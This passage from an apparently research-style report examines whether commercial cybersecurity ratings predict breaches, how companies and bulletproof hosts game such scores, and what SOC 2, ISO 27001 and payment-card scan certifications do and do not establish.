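The US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security partly funded the work. Two of the researchers also worked at a private company, QuadMetrics, and the paper suggests commercial uses in checking suppliers and pricing insurance.

### Why most flagged companies escape

The program flags 90% of future victims, but the share of flagged companies that become victims also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose a rater as accurate as this program scores 10,000 companies, and 2% of them have a breach within a year.

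| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged companies, or about 16%, have a breach. The other 84% are false alarms. Companies without a breach are so much more common that the 10% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of breached companies flagged correctly. A customer who drops every flagged supplier will mostly drop suppliers that would not have had a breach.

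The flag is still useful. A flagged company is almost eight times as likely to have a breach as the average company, and only about 1 in 440 unflagged companies has one.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more victims. Liu and colleagues could also set their program to flag 80% of victims and 5% of other companies. In the same example, the program would flag 650 companies, of which 160 (25%) would have a breach. It would miss 40 victims instead of 20.

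A rater's "accuracy" can be meaningless. In Liu and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of organisations were victims, so a program that called every organisation safe would have been right more than 99% of the time.

### Infections are not breaches

The study by Edwards and colleagues mainly predicts botnet infections, and it tests individual indicators, not BitSight's overall rating. BitSight has still promoted it as proof that its ratings work, including in Campanelli's post on the company's website, *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*. BitSight supplied the study's data, and Jacobs worked there when he did the research.

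Among organisations with any infections, those with more encryption errors or risky open services tended to have more infected machines per employee, but the correlations were only 0.14 to 0.18. File sharing correlated far more strongly with infection rates, at 0.73. Together the indicators explained just under half of the variation in infection rates.

Edwards and colleagues also report that organisations with file sharing had 318 times the infection rate of those without. This figure is misleading because their equation gives it for an organisation that shares one file per employee, and 90% of the organisations with any file sharing had fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the equation gives about 12 times the infection rate.

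Edwards and colleagues looked briefly at breaches and found that organisations with a breach were more likely to have infections or file sharing. They call the result preliminary, and it could simply reflect size, because a company with 50,000 employees has more chances of all three than a company with 50.

### Hospitals and insurance claims

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compared the overall ratings BitSight provided for 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with those for 331 similar hospitals that had not.

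Their model adjusted for lasting differences between hospitals, such as size and ownership, and used only ratings from before each breach. Each extra point on the rating was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which would compound to about 45% lower odds for a 100-point rise.

The study also estimates that a hospital rated 300 has a 49% chance of a breach in a year, but this does not apply to hospitals in general because Choi and Johnson deliberately chose a sample in which almost half the hospitals had a breach at some point. Only about 1% of the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from had a breach in a given year. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 77%. Many hospital breaches involve lost or stolen records or staff misusing their access, which a scan can't detect directly.

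*Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, a 2022 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, is a more direct test of the rating across industries. The broker matched BitSight's ratings to about 12,000 of its clients and counted the attacks they reported to insurers between 2018 and 2021. It used the rating from the start of each year, so that year's attacks could not have already affected the rating. The average incident rate was 2.35% a year.

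| BitSight rating | Incidents compared with companies rated 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 times |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

A company rated 760 is hardly any safer than one rated 710, but a rating below 650 does indicate a meaningfully higher risk. Even so, at least roughly nine in ten of the worst-rated companies had no incident in a given year. The best group's incident rate can't have been higher than the average of 2.35%, so the worst group's can't have been much above 11%.

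Four of the grades that make up BitSight's rating predicted incidents better than the rating itself. The best predictor was "patching cadence", which measures how many systems have known flaws and how quickly the company fixes them. Marsh McLennan explains that BitSight had given the most predictive grades too little weight and planned to correct this.

Of the misconfigurations Liu and colleagues studied, those involving certificates were the most useful for predicting incidents, but they had only a weak link to insurance claims. One plausible reason is that many of the incidents in their study were attacks on websites, and an indicator that predicts one kind of attack may be nearly useless for another.

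Marsh McLennan did not give BitSight access to its claims data. But the two companies were business partners and planned joint research, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*. BitSight's publicity for the study mentions the 365,000 organisations in the data it handed over, but the results are based on the 12,000 that Marsh McLennan could match.

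### Do raters agree with one another?

If several raters measured the same thing well, they would give a company similar scores. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021) tested this on their own university, the University at Albany, in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*. They invited ten raters, and four agreed to take part. To compare the scores, they divided each one by the highest score possible on that rater's scale.

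| Rater | Score | Share of maximum | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| BitSight | 540–570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages make the raters' scores look closer than they were. BitSight's scale starts at 250, so a score of 540 to 570 is only 45% to 49% of the way up. But ComplyScore relies mainly on questionnaires and had not finished its assessment, so its high score isn't a fair comparison. The three raters that relied on scans all rated the university poorly.

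They agreed less on the reasons. BitSight warned of probable botnet infections and devices that attackers might already have exploited, while RiskRecon gave the university a perfect 10 for having no current compromises. A security team deciding what to fix would get contradictory advice from the two reports.

One university is far too small a sample to show how much raters disagree in general, but CyberCompare also got significantly different findings when it asked several vendors to scan the same test domain.

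### The case for a weak signal

In *Security Ratings Are a Dangerous Fantasy*, Junio (2020), who then ran the security software company Expanse, argues that ratings do not predict breaches at all. Junio blames inaccurate network maps, out-of-date data and weights based on product managers' opinions. Marsh McLennan's results contradict the claim that ratings predict nothing, but they support the complaint about weights.

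Out-of-date data probably matters less for prediction than Junio suggests. Edwards and colleagues found that their measures changed little over a year, and Liu and colleagues predicted incidents up to a year ahead about as well as a month ahead. Old data matters more to a company that has fixed a fault and is waiting for its rating to recover before a contract is signed.

Incorrect maps of which networks belong to which companies are a more serious problem, for the same reasons as with hosts. Cloud computing makes the problem worse because when a company moves its systems to a cloud, its own network appears to shrink and the cloud provider's appears to grow.

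Even a perfect map of a company's systems would leave out a good deal. The American Bankers Association, whose members are often rated, notes that a scan treats an unused server like one connected to critical systems. A bank that sensibly patches the critical server first can therefore lose points for the unused one. The scan also misses staff training and the internal barriers that stop an intruder from getting further. Because banks must report more of their breaches than many other companies, a rating that counts reported breaches can make them look less secure than they are.

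Defenders of ratings argue that a large company may have thousands of suppliers and can't inspect them all. They mostly don't claim that a score can replace a proper assessment. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2025), from the rater ISS-Corporate, says that 30% of reported incidents involve a vendor or other business partner, and that scores save work for both sides. An article in Lawfare adds that an inside assessment needs access that is often hard to get.

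This argument holds even if ratings are much less accurate than Liu and colleagues' program. Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 suppliers will have a breach this year, and a rating flags half of those 20 and a quarter of the rest. The bank would have 255 flagged suppliers to inspect, including 10 future victims. If it picked 255 suppliers at random, it would expect to find about 5. The rating helps the bank inspect about twice as many future victims, although 96% of the flagged suppliers will have no breach.

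The American Bankers Association recommends, roughly, that a bank can look more closely at a supplier whose score is low or falling, but should not choose or reject a supplier on the score alone. Scores would be a poor basis for comparing two AI developers or two cloud providers, because the customer would be relying on one or two scores instead of an average over hundreds.

### Once companies aim at the score

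None of these studies covers incidents after 2021, and the correlations they found may weaken as more companies start working on their scores.

Edwards and colleagues think most of their indicators are only symptoms of how well a company manages its security. An expired certificate is unlikely to cause a botnet infection, but a company that lets its certificates expire probably neglects other security tasks too. Renewing the certificate removes the symptom without improving how the company manages its security.

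In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 companies are careless and have a 6% chance of a breach each year, while the other 800 are careful and have a 1% chance. Together they can expect 20 breaches a year. Expired certificates turn up at 80% of the careless companies and 10% of the careful ones, so a rater who looks for them would flag 240 companies, which account for about 10 of the 20 expected breaches.

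Now suppose three quarters of the flagged companies renew their certificates and change nothing else. The rater then flags only 60 companies, which account for fewer than 3 of the 20 breaches. Scores have improved, but there are as many breaches as before. A rater who checked only the flagged companies wouldn't notice the problem, because 4.3% of them still have a breach. The change shows up among the unflagged companies, whose breach rate has risen from 1.3% to 1.9%.

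Liu and colleagues tested whether someone could mislead their program, but only by adding false incident reports to its training data or hiding real ones. They did not test what happens when organisations change the features the program measures.

The Chamber's principles make this kind of response easier, because the information a company needs to correct errors also shows it how to gain points with the least effort.

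Patching should remain a more reliable measure than certificates when companies try to raise their ratings. Attackers use known flaws to break in, so a company that fixes them faster for the sake of its rating also becomes harder to breach. If BitSight gives patching more weight, as Marsh McLennan's results suggest it should, its rating could predict breaches better and give companies a better incentive, provided that they don't just hide the flaws from the scanner.

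## How can a provider raise its score without becoming safer?

A company can raise its score by improving its security or by working on the score alone. Most would presumably do some of both, depending on what each costs. The model below is invented for illustration, but its approach comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics article on how to pay workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them.

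### Two ways to earn a point

Let *e* be the company's protective effort, such as replacing outdated servers, and let *g* be effort that moves only the score, such as hiding those servers from a scan. The score is

Score = a·e + b·g

where a and b are the points gained from one unit of each. The first units of effort are cheap and later ones cost more, so the total cost is k_e·e²/2 + k_g·g²/2. Each point is worth w to the company, in contracts won or lower insurance premiums. The company then chooses *e* and *g* to maximise

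w(a·e + b·g) − k_e·e²/2 − k_g·g²/2

It keeps adding effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns. For protective effort, the next unit earns w·a and costs k_e·e. For gaming, it earns w·b and costs k_g·g. This gives

e = w·a/k_e and g = w·b/k_g

Suppose a and b are both 1. Let k_e be 4 and k_g be 1, because replacing a server disrupts the business and hiding it doesn't. If each point is worth 8, the company chooses e = 2 and g = 8. Its score rises by 10 points, but only 2 of them (20%) reflect better protection. Doubling the value of a point doubles both kinds of effort, so the company is better protected, but the share stays at 20%.

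Gaming can also reverse a ranking. A second company that finds protection easier (k_e = 2) and gaming harder (k_g = 4) chooses e = 4 and g = 2, for a gain of 6 points. It gains 4 points less than the first company despite making twice the protective effort.

### When the security team is short of time

In this version of the model, a scorecard always does some good because it raises *e*. That may not be true if the two kinds of effort compete for the same staff.

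A third activity, *u*, is protection that the rater can't see, such as training employees or separating internal systems. The company values each unit at 6 because it fears break-ins, and the total cost is u²/2. Every unit of *e*, *g* or *u* also takes one day of the security team's time, and the team has 7 days a month.

| | No scorecard | Each point worth 0.8 | Each point worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
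| Measured protection (*e*) | 0 days | 0.2 days | 1 day |
| Gaming (*g*) | 0 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| Unmeasured protection (*u*) | 6 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 5 |

At a low reward, all the work just fits into the 7 days, so the team doesn't cut unmeasured protection. At the high reward, the team would need 16 days to do everything it wants, so it has to cut back. It divides its time so that one more day would be worth the same (4) on any of the three activities. The two kinds of protective work together fall from 6 days to 3, while the score rises from 0 to 5.

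Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers whose pay depends on test results and who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. They prove that if the unmeasured part of the work is essential and both parts compete for the contractor's attention, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed.

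The equivalent for security would be to have no scorecard. But the proof assumes a contractor with no preference of their own about how to divide their time, while a company has its own reasons to avoid a break-in. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a milder remedy: give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company that hires separate staff to handle its rating would not take time from the other 6 days of work.

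### When a scoring rule leads to real work

A rater can't change what protection costs, but it can choose which indicators to count and how to weight them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when those choices are enough to make real work the better option for whoever is being scored. In their main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and homework. The student can study, which improves both, or cheat on the test and copy the homework.

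The same reasoning applies to a rater with two indicators, say outdated software and infected machines. Suppose a day of proper maintenance improves each indicator by 2 points. Each indicator also has a shortcut that improves it by 3 points a day but doesn't affect the other. A shortcut is the faster way to improve a single indicator, but matching a day of maintenance on both takes 2/3 of a day on each shortcut, or 4/3 days in total.

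Matching a day of maintenance with shortcuts takes more than a day, so the rater can make maintenance worthwhile by balancing the weights. If each indicator counts for half the score, maintenance earns 2 points a day and either shortcut earns 1.5. If outdated software counts for 80%, maintenance still earns 2, but the software shortcut earns 2.4. Maintenance earns more than either shortcut only if each indicator has less than two thirds of the weight.

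If maintenance improved each indicator by only 1 point a day, the shortcuts could achieve the same improvement in 2/3 of a day, and no choice of weights would lead the provider to choose maintenance. A more complex formula would not help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards better indicators can bring about the desired work, a weighted sum can too.

Adding indicators makes a score harder to game if the same security work improves all of them but a company has to game each one separately. This protection fails when one trick improves many indicators at once. For example, a company that blocks the rater's scanner improves every indicator that comes from the scan, however the rater weights them. The rater would need an indicator from another source, such as a sinkhole that records connections from the company's infected machines.

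Miller and colleagues look at the costs instead of the weights. In one of their examples, a rule that rewards only a symptom of quality produces an average improvement of

I(*f*) = −C₁₂

where C₁₂ measures how much work on the cause of quality raises the cost of work on the symptom. The rule therefore improves quality only if C₁₂ is negative, meaning that each kind of work makes the other cheaper.

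The two-effort model had no such interaction, but including c·e·g in the costs adds one. A company that compiles a list of its servers to answer a rater's questions may find updating them easier, which would make c negative. With c = −1, protective effort rises from 2 to 5.3. But a company that hides servers from scanners may also hide them from its own staff. With c = 1, protective effort falls to zero and the whole rise in the score comes from gaming.

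Both papers assume that the rated party knows the rule, but commercial raters keep their formulas secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't think secrecy is a reliable defence, because people can work out much of the rule from the scores, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers companies that only partly understand the rule and assumes they want a good chance of passing, not the highest possible score. This is probably realistic for a supplier whose customer demands a B, since it has no reason to raise its score further once it has the B.

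A rater who expects gaming could make the rule stricter, but then even a well-protected company might have to start gaming to pass. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites earlier research in which stricter rules forced even qualified people to work on the features being scored in order to pass.

### Hiding from the scanner

Researchers have documented that hosting companies block scanners, but not that they do it to improve a rating. In *On the Origin of Scanning*, Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020) scanned nearly all public IPv4 addresses (the older, more common kind) from several places at once, including universities in five countries and Censys, a company that scans the Internet continuously and whose data many researchers use. They repeated the scans three times between October and December 2019.

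Censys could not reach about 2.9 million web servers, or 5% of the total, in any of the three rounds. The universities scanning from a single address missed an average of 0.68%. Three hosting companies with less than 4% of all web servers accounted for 67% of those that Censys missed. At two of the three, more than 99.99% of servers were unreachable in every round. Censys also missed 43% of the web servers in Bangladesh and 27% of those in South Africa, mainly because of one of these companies.

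Wan and colleagues did not establish why the companies blocked Censys. One ordinary reason to block it is that it scanned at least 100 times as often as the other sources. Some blocking is automatic. A German university's servers answered every scanner for the first two hours, and after that only a scanner that spread its traffic over 64 addresses could reach them. The university's network staff confirmed that their defences worked this way.

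Not every server that a scanner missed had been blocked. The scanners in Brazil and Japan, which had never scanned the whole Internet before, still missed more web servers than the scanners in Australia and the United States. The German scanner lost so much traffic in some Italian networks that a poor connection was a more likely explanation than blocking.

A company could block well-known scanners without much difficulty. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023) compared 22 months of scanning traffic with public lists of organisations that admit to scanning, and matched 7,974 addresses to 29 of these organisations. Blocking these addresses would do little to stop an attacker, who can scan from other addresses.

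How much a company gains by blocking a scanner depends on how the rater measures the company's size. Suppose a host has 10,000 addresses and 2,000 servers, 200 of them outdated, and blocks the scanner from half of the servers. If the rater divides by the number of registered addresses, the rate falls from 20 outdated servers per 1,000 addresses to 10. If the rater divides by the number of servers it reached, the rate stays at 10%, unless the host blocks a larger share of the outdated servers than of the others.

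Raters can defend themselves by scanning from more than one network. Wan and colleagues found that two or three sufficiently different locations together reached 98% to 99% of web servers. A large gap between the results from an address known to be the rater's and those from an unfamiliar one would be worth investigating. Censys has changed and expanded its addresses since the study, so the share of servers it misses may be quite different today.

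A company can also hide details without hiding the server, such as the version numbers of its software.

### Moving the bad customers

The best-documented evasion comes from criminals. Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, so a rater could easily find them by looking for networks with an unusual concentration of abuse. Many later closed or left those networks and rented servers from legitimate hosts. They did this to avoid blocklists and the police, but it also defeats a scorecard that counts abuse by network.

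*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues) examined 30,000 blacklisted addresses from three days in July 2016 and found only 50 in networks known to be bulletproof. About 80% were in blocks that a provider had split off from its own range, often for a customer or reseller.

The researchers easily became resellers for two hosting companies by inventing a person and registering a domain. One company checked a phone number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers and blocks of IP addresses from both, for $79 and $215 a month.

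They then trained a program to recognise malicious blocks from registration records and domain data. Between December 2015 and August 2016 it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks, but this is only an estimate of how many were malicious. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged blocks by hand and found one false alarm. The program recognised only a third of the blocks where they had themselves bought space from criminal hosts, so it probably missed many malicious blocks.

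Some networks replaced their blocks quickly. Alrwais and colleagues took a snapshot of the registration records every ten days and measured turnover as

(blocks added + blocks dropped) / total blocks

The highest average turnover was 19.7% per snapshot. Across all the networks, dropped blocks had lasted 120 days on average, while the program took about 130 days to flag blocks it had not flagged at the start. A network that replaces its blocks fast enough could therefore drop them before the program flags them. But normal business also produces turnover, as customers come and go.

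Alrwais and colleagues also found that the parent company of one host, ColoCrossing, had several subsidiaries with different names and their own network numbers. They confirmed one link by buying a package from a differently named company and receiving an invoice from ColoCrossing's parent. Address blocks moved between these companies, and neither the program nor other network ratings singled them out. The researchers say it is unclear whether this was meant to evade ratings or was harmless.

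A host could improve its score by moving abusive domains to a sister company with a new name. Suppose the host has 100,000 domains, 500 of them bad, for a rate of 5 per 1,000. It moves 10,000 domains, including 400 of the bad ones, to the sister company. The original host now has 100 bad domains among 90,000, or 1.1 per 1,000, although the two companies together still have 500. The sister company has 40 per 1,000, but it is new and few customers have heard of it.

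A rater who knows that the two have the same owner can combine them again. Alrwais and colleagues did something similar by linking registration records that shared an email address or organisation name, and found an average of eight records per owner.

### What the seized records of MaxiDed reveal

Linking records works only if the records exist. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) were able to check this in *Platforms in Everything* using a provider's internal records, which researchers rarely get. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, and seized seven years of its business records, covering orders, payments and the address of each server it had rented out.

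MaxiDed had no network or registered addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers from 394 legitimate hosts, and many offers listed the kinds of abuse allowed. Fifteen of those hosts supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants could use hundreds of others.

The researchers sampled ten such servers at each of 22 reputable hosts and looked up who was responsible for the addresses. For 76% of the servers, the records listed only the legitimate host. For the other 24%, they listed another customer or reseller, but never MaxiDed. A scorecard would usually have counted the abuse against the legitimate host, where it would have barely shown.

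For example, a hypothetical criminal host with 2,000 domains in its own network, 1,000 of them bad, has a rate of 500 bad domains per 1,000. If it spreads 500 of the bad domains evenly across 15 other hosts with 100,000 domains each, each of those hosts gets about 33, which raises its rate by only about 0.33 per 1,000.

Blocklists missed most of MaxiDed's domains. In 2017 its customers' servers hosted 3,573 domains, of which Spamhaus listed 696, or 19%. Google's list of dangerous sites had 71 and the phishing list Phishtank had 18. Some customers were legitimate, so even a perfect list would have omitted some domains, but Noroozian and colleagues still considered the coverage disappointing.

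The records also suggest that removal times can mislead. MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and lost their money if a host shut them down early, so those with the riskiest plans chose short rentals. The median rental was 31 days for servers that allowed attackers to fake their address and 91 days for servers that allowed no abuse. When a short rental ends, the abuse goes offline without any action by the host, and a rater who measures how long abuse lasts might credit the host with a quick response.

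Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* reports that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers in legitimate clouds and change addresses to evade blocklists. Intel 471 sells information about such threats, but its account matches what researchers found in MaxiDed's data.

In most of these cases, the criminal host avoids having a score rather than trying to improve one, and the hosts it rents from get slightly worse scores than they otherwise would. A legitimate host that moves troublesome customers to a subsidiary is a different problem, and there is much weaker evidence that this happens.

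### Looking bigger

In principle, a host can lower its abuse rate without reducing abuse by increasing the number that the rater divides by. A host with 60 incidents and 10,000 addresses has a rate of 6 per 1,000. If it acquires another 10,000 addresses and leaves them unused, the rate drops to 3 per 1,000.

IP addresses cost money, so few hosts would buy them only to improve a ranking. A host that already owns unused addresses, or acquires a company that does, gets the better ranking at no extra cost, perhaps without intending to.

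For domain registries, the equivalent would be to give domains away. But this could easily backfire, because top-level domains with free registration had a lot of phishing.

Raters are harder to fool when they use several measures of size, as the ranking of Dutch hosts does, because empty addresses affect only one measure.

### Fixing only what counts

A company can also choose real repairs by their effect on the score. Each repair may do some good, but the company neglects more urgent work that earns no points, as in the model with the 7 days. It could choose repairs the same way before an announced test, or pick an auditor who is unlikely to look further.

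Red Sift's 2023 article *How does a customer improve their security rating company score?* says customers spend time working out how each change in a security rating company's formula will affect their scores. This is weak evidence, because Red Sift sells security products and wrote the article for its marketing blog.

Most of Red Sift's advice would make a company safer. It recommends keeping an up-to-date list of all systems exposed to the Internet, patching regularly and closing ports that the public shouldn't see. It also tells companies to decide which systems matter most, since they can't fix everything. Prioritizing this way can lower a company's score, because a scan treats an unused server the same as a critical one.

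According to Red Sift, a repair can take weeks or months to show up in the score. A company with a contract to sign next month would therefore have a reason to prioritize the repairs that show up fastest, even if another repair is more important.

Companies can also buy help with improving their scores, sometimes from the raters themselves. Red Sift describes a sales pitch in which a rater tells a company that potential customers can see its score, so it had better subscribe too. A subscriber may learn about real faults sooner and fix them, but it may also learn which changes earn the most points. An equally well-protected competitor that doesn't subscribe would then look worse. Paying for advice is different from paying for the score itself, which would require the rater to cheat.

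### Disputing true findings and accusing rivals

A company could abuse its right to challenge a rating by disputing findings it knows are true. This possibility follows from how the process works.

Suppose a rater lists 100 faults for a company, of which 80 are real and 20 belong to someone else. The company disputes all 100. The rater removes 18 of the 20 wrong entries, but it also takes the company's word on 8 real ones and removes those. The rater now lists 74 faults, although the company still has 80.

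The rater can't always check what a company tells it, such as a host's claim that a bad server belongs to a reseller. Public records are little help, since they named only the legitimate host for three quarters of the MaxiDed servers sampled. A rater would reject many honest complaints if it required proof from public records, but would accept some dishonest ones if it didn't.

In a ranking, a company can also move up if a rival moves down. Someone could try to lower a rival's rank by submitting false abuse reports about it or by arranging real abuse on its service. Abuse lists already contain errors that are presumably accidental, such as the entry for microsoft.com. Korczyński and Noroozian complain that the lists' makers don't clearly document how they collect the data or how accurate it is. This makes it hard for a rater to judge how well a list would withstand deliberate false reports.

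Small providers would be the easiest to target with false reports. A single false report would give a host with 100 domains a rate of 10 per 1,000, four times the 2015 average of 2.5. Doubling the rate of a host with 100,000 domains and an average rate would take about 250 false reports, which the makers of the list would be more likely to notice. Anyone who tried this would also risk legal trouble, so it seems less attractive than most of the other options.

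### Why gaming is hard to observe

The most detailed evidence concerns a criminal host, MaxiDed, because police had seized its servers. Noroozian and colleagues could see from the seized data what MaxiDed was doing, and could check that data against a wiretap that had run for more than two years. Nobody has comparable access to an ordinary company that is trying to improve its BitSight rating. Such a company may not see its actions as gaming if its security team has a target score and looks for the quickest way to reach it.

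Gaming and improvement can look identical from the outside. An outdated server disappears from the scan whether the company has replaced it or hidden it. A company may create a new subsidiary to hide abuse, save tax or enter another market. Even when researchers can prove the behaviour, as with the blocking of Censys, they usually can't prove the motive. The motive hardly matters to a customer, because a score that rises without any improvement in security is equally misleading whether or not anyone intended it.

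A rater could test whether higher scores reflect better security by tracking companies' incidents after their scores rise. If the improvement is real, these companies should have about as few incidents as companies that had good scores all along. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* proposes that a decision-maker can use people's responses to a rule to discover which features affect the outcome. A rater could learn this way that expired certificates are only a symptom of poor security.

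Telling real improvement from cosmetic improvement takes a lot of data because breaches are rare. Suppose, roughly in line with Marsh McLennan's results, that 4.8% of companies with poor ratings and 1.5% of those with good ratings have an incident each year, and that 100 companies climb from poor to good ratings. One or two should have an incident in the following year if their improvement is real, and about five if it is only cosmetic, a difference small enough to be chance. With 1,000 companies, the expected numbers would be 15 and 48, which is a clear difference.

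An insurer or a large rater could assemble a group of that size from its claims or rating histories. The test can't be run on GPU clouds or AI developers because there are far too few of them.

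## Do audits and certificates measure more than scans do?

An auditor can check things that a scan from the Internet can't, such as whether a company closes the accounts of people who leave. A good audit therefore covers much more of what protects a company than a BitSight rating does. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides which systems to include, and auditors may still test very little of what they can access.

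### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

American customers often ask a cloud or software supplier for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, the rules and routines it uses to prevent problems. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or accurate data processing.

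The criteria are general. For example, they require a company to restrict access to its systems but mostly let it choose how. The company describes its own controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Two suppliers with equally clean reports may therefore protect themselves quite differently.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a company has a rule that people lose their access within a day of leaving. For Type I, the auditor reads the rule and checks that there is a process for carrying it out. For Type II, the auditor also picks some people who left during the period and looks up when their accounts were closed.

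ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks whether a company identifies its risks, decides what to do about each one and reviews the results. The company goes through the standard's list of 93 controls and explains any it leaves out.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The company | The company | The company |
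| Who pays | The company | The company | The company |
| Time covered | One date | Usually 3 to 12 months | Three-year certificate with yearly check-ups |
| Main question | Are the controls well designed? | Did they also work? | Does the company manage its risks systematically? |
| Must the auditor try to break in? | No | No | No |

Many companies hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, and show the results to their auditor. But the company sets the limits of that test too. RAND's security levels for model weights name an attacker that the company must be able to stop, but neither standard does. A company can therefore follow sensible routines and pass its audit, yet be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

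An accurate certificate can be misleading if its scope is narrow. For example, a GPU cloud with four data centres might certify only its head office and one of the four. A customer whose processors are in another building would learn little from the certificate. The customer would have to read the scope statement to discover this, because the logo on the cloud's website doesn't show which sites are covered.

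Audits are also limited by sampling. Suppose 200 people left a company last year and 10 of them kept their access by mistake. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random has about a 25% chance of picking none of the 10. If only one person kept access, the auditor has an 87.5% chance of missing it, and an attacker may need only one account. Sampling is a reasonable way to test whether a routine generally works, but it doesn't establish that an attacker has no way in. A scan can check every machine it reaches and repeat the check every month, but it doesn't show who has an account.

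### A faulty shop that six scanners certified

Outsiders can rarely test auditors, because a company would have to volunteer for an audit with known faults in place. Payment card certificates are easier to study, since anyone with a website can order one. Shops that handle card data must comply with a security standard written by a council that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up. They must submit proof of compliance to keep their accounts with the banks that process their payments.

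For most shops, the proof is a questionnaire they fill in themselves and a quarterly remote scan. Only shops with more than about 6 million transactions a year, and some with more than 1 million, must have an on-site audit.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The remaining six of the 35 were in how the shop stored and displayed card numbers and passwords, which a remote scanner can't check.

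The researchers ordered scans from six companies. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and then ordered another to get the certificate, as a merchant who cared only about the certificate would do.

| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
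| 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six certified the shop while it was still sending sensitive information unencrypted. None of them found the two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through a login form.

Some of these misses reflect the limits of remote scanning more than carelessness. A scanner can't attack a live shop too aggressively without disrupting it, and when Rahaman and colleagues tried four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws that the card scanners had missed, they also missed most of them. Leniency better explains why several scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the Internet, which should have meant automatic failure, and still certified the shop.

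More expensive scanners weren't reliably stricter. The most expensive one left more flaws in place than the $250 one. Scanner 4 used scanner 1's technology, found the same flaws and cost a sixth as much. A merchant who only wants to pass has no reason to choose scanner 2, which required the most repairs.

Even so, certification led to repairs. The shop certified by scanner 2 had fixed 22 of its 29 detectable flaws, and the one certified by scanner 3 had fixed 4. But a customer who knows only that a shop "passed" can't tell how much it improved. Scanners have to pass a test on a prepared system to get the council's approval, yet the four approved ones still left between 7 and 18 flaws.

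Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a low-impact scanner that covered 17 of the flaws and ran it on 1,203 real online shops. Of these, 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. Large companies with stricter requirements can fail too. The American retailer Target counted as compliant in 2013, when thieves exploited weaknesses inside its network and took the details of 40 million cards.

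### Who applies for a certificate

A certificate that is easy to get may appeal most to companies with something to hide. Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) by comparing websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe. The comparison used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

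The seal presumably drew less honest shops rather than making shops less honest. A well-known shop doesn't need a seal to attract customers, while a dubious one gains a lot from it and will apply if the checks are light. Sites approved by BBBOnline, a stricter programme, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so tougher checks seem to change who applies. Edelman measured honest dealing more than resistance to hackers, but the same incentive exists for security certificates.

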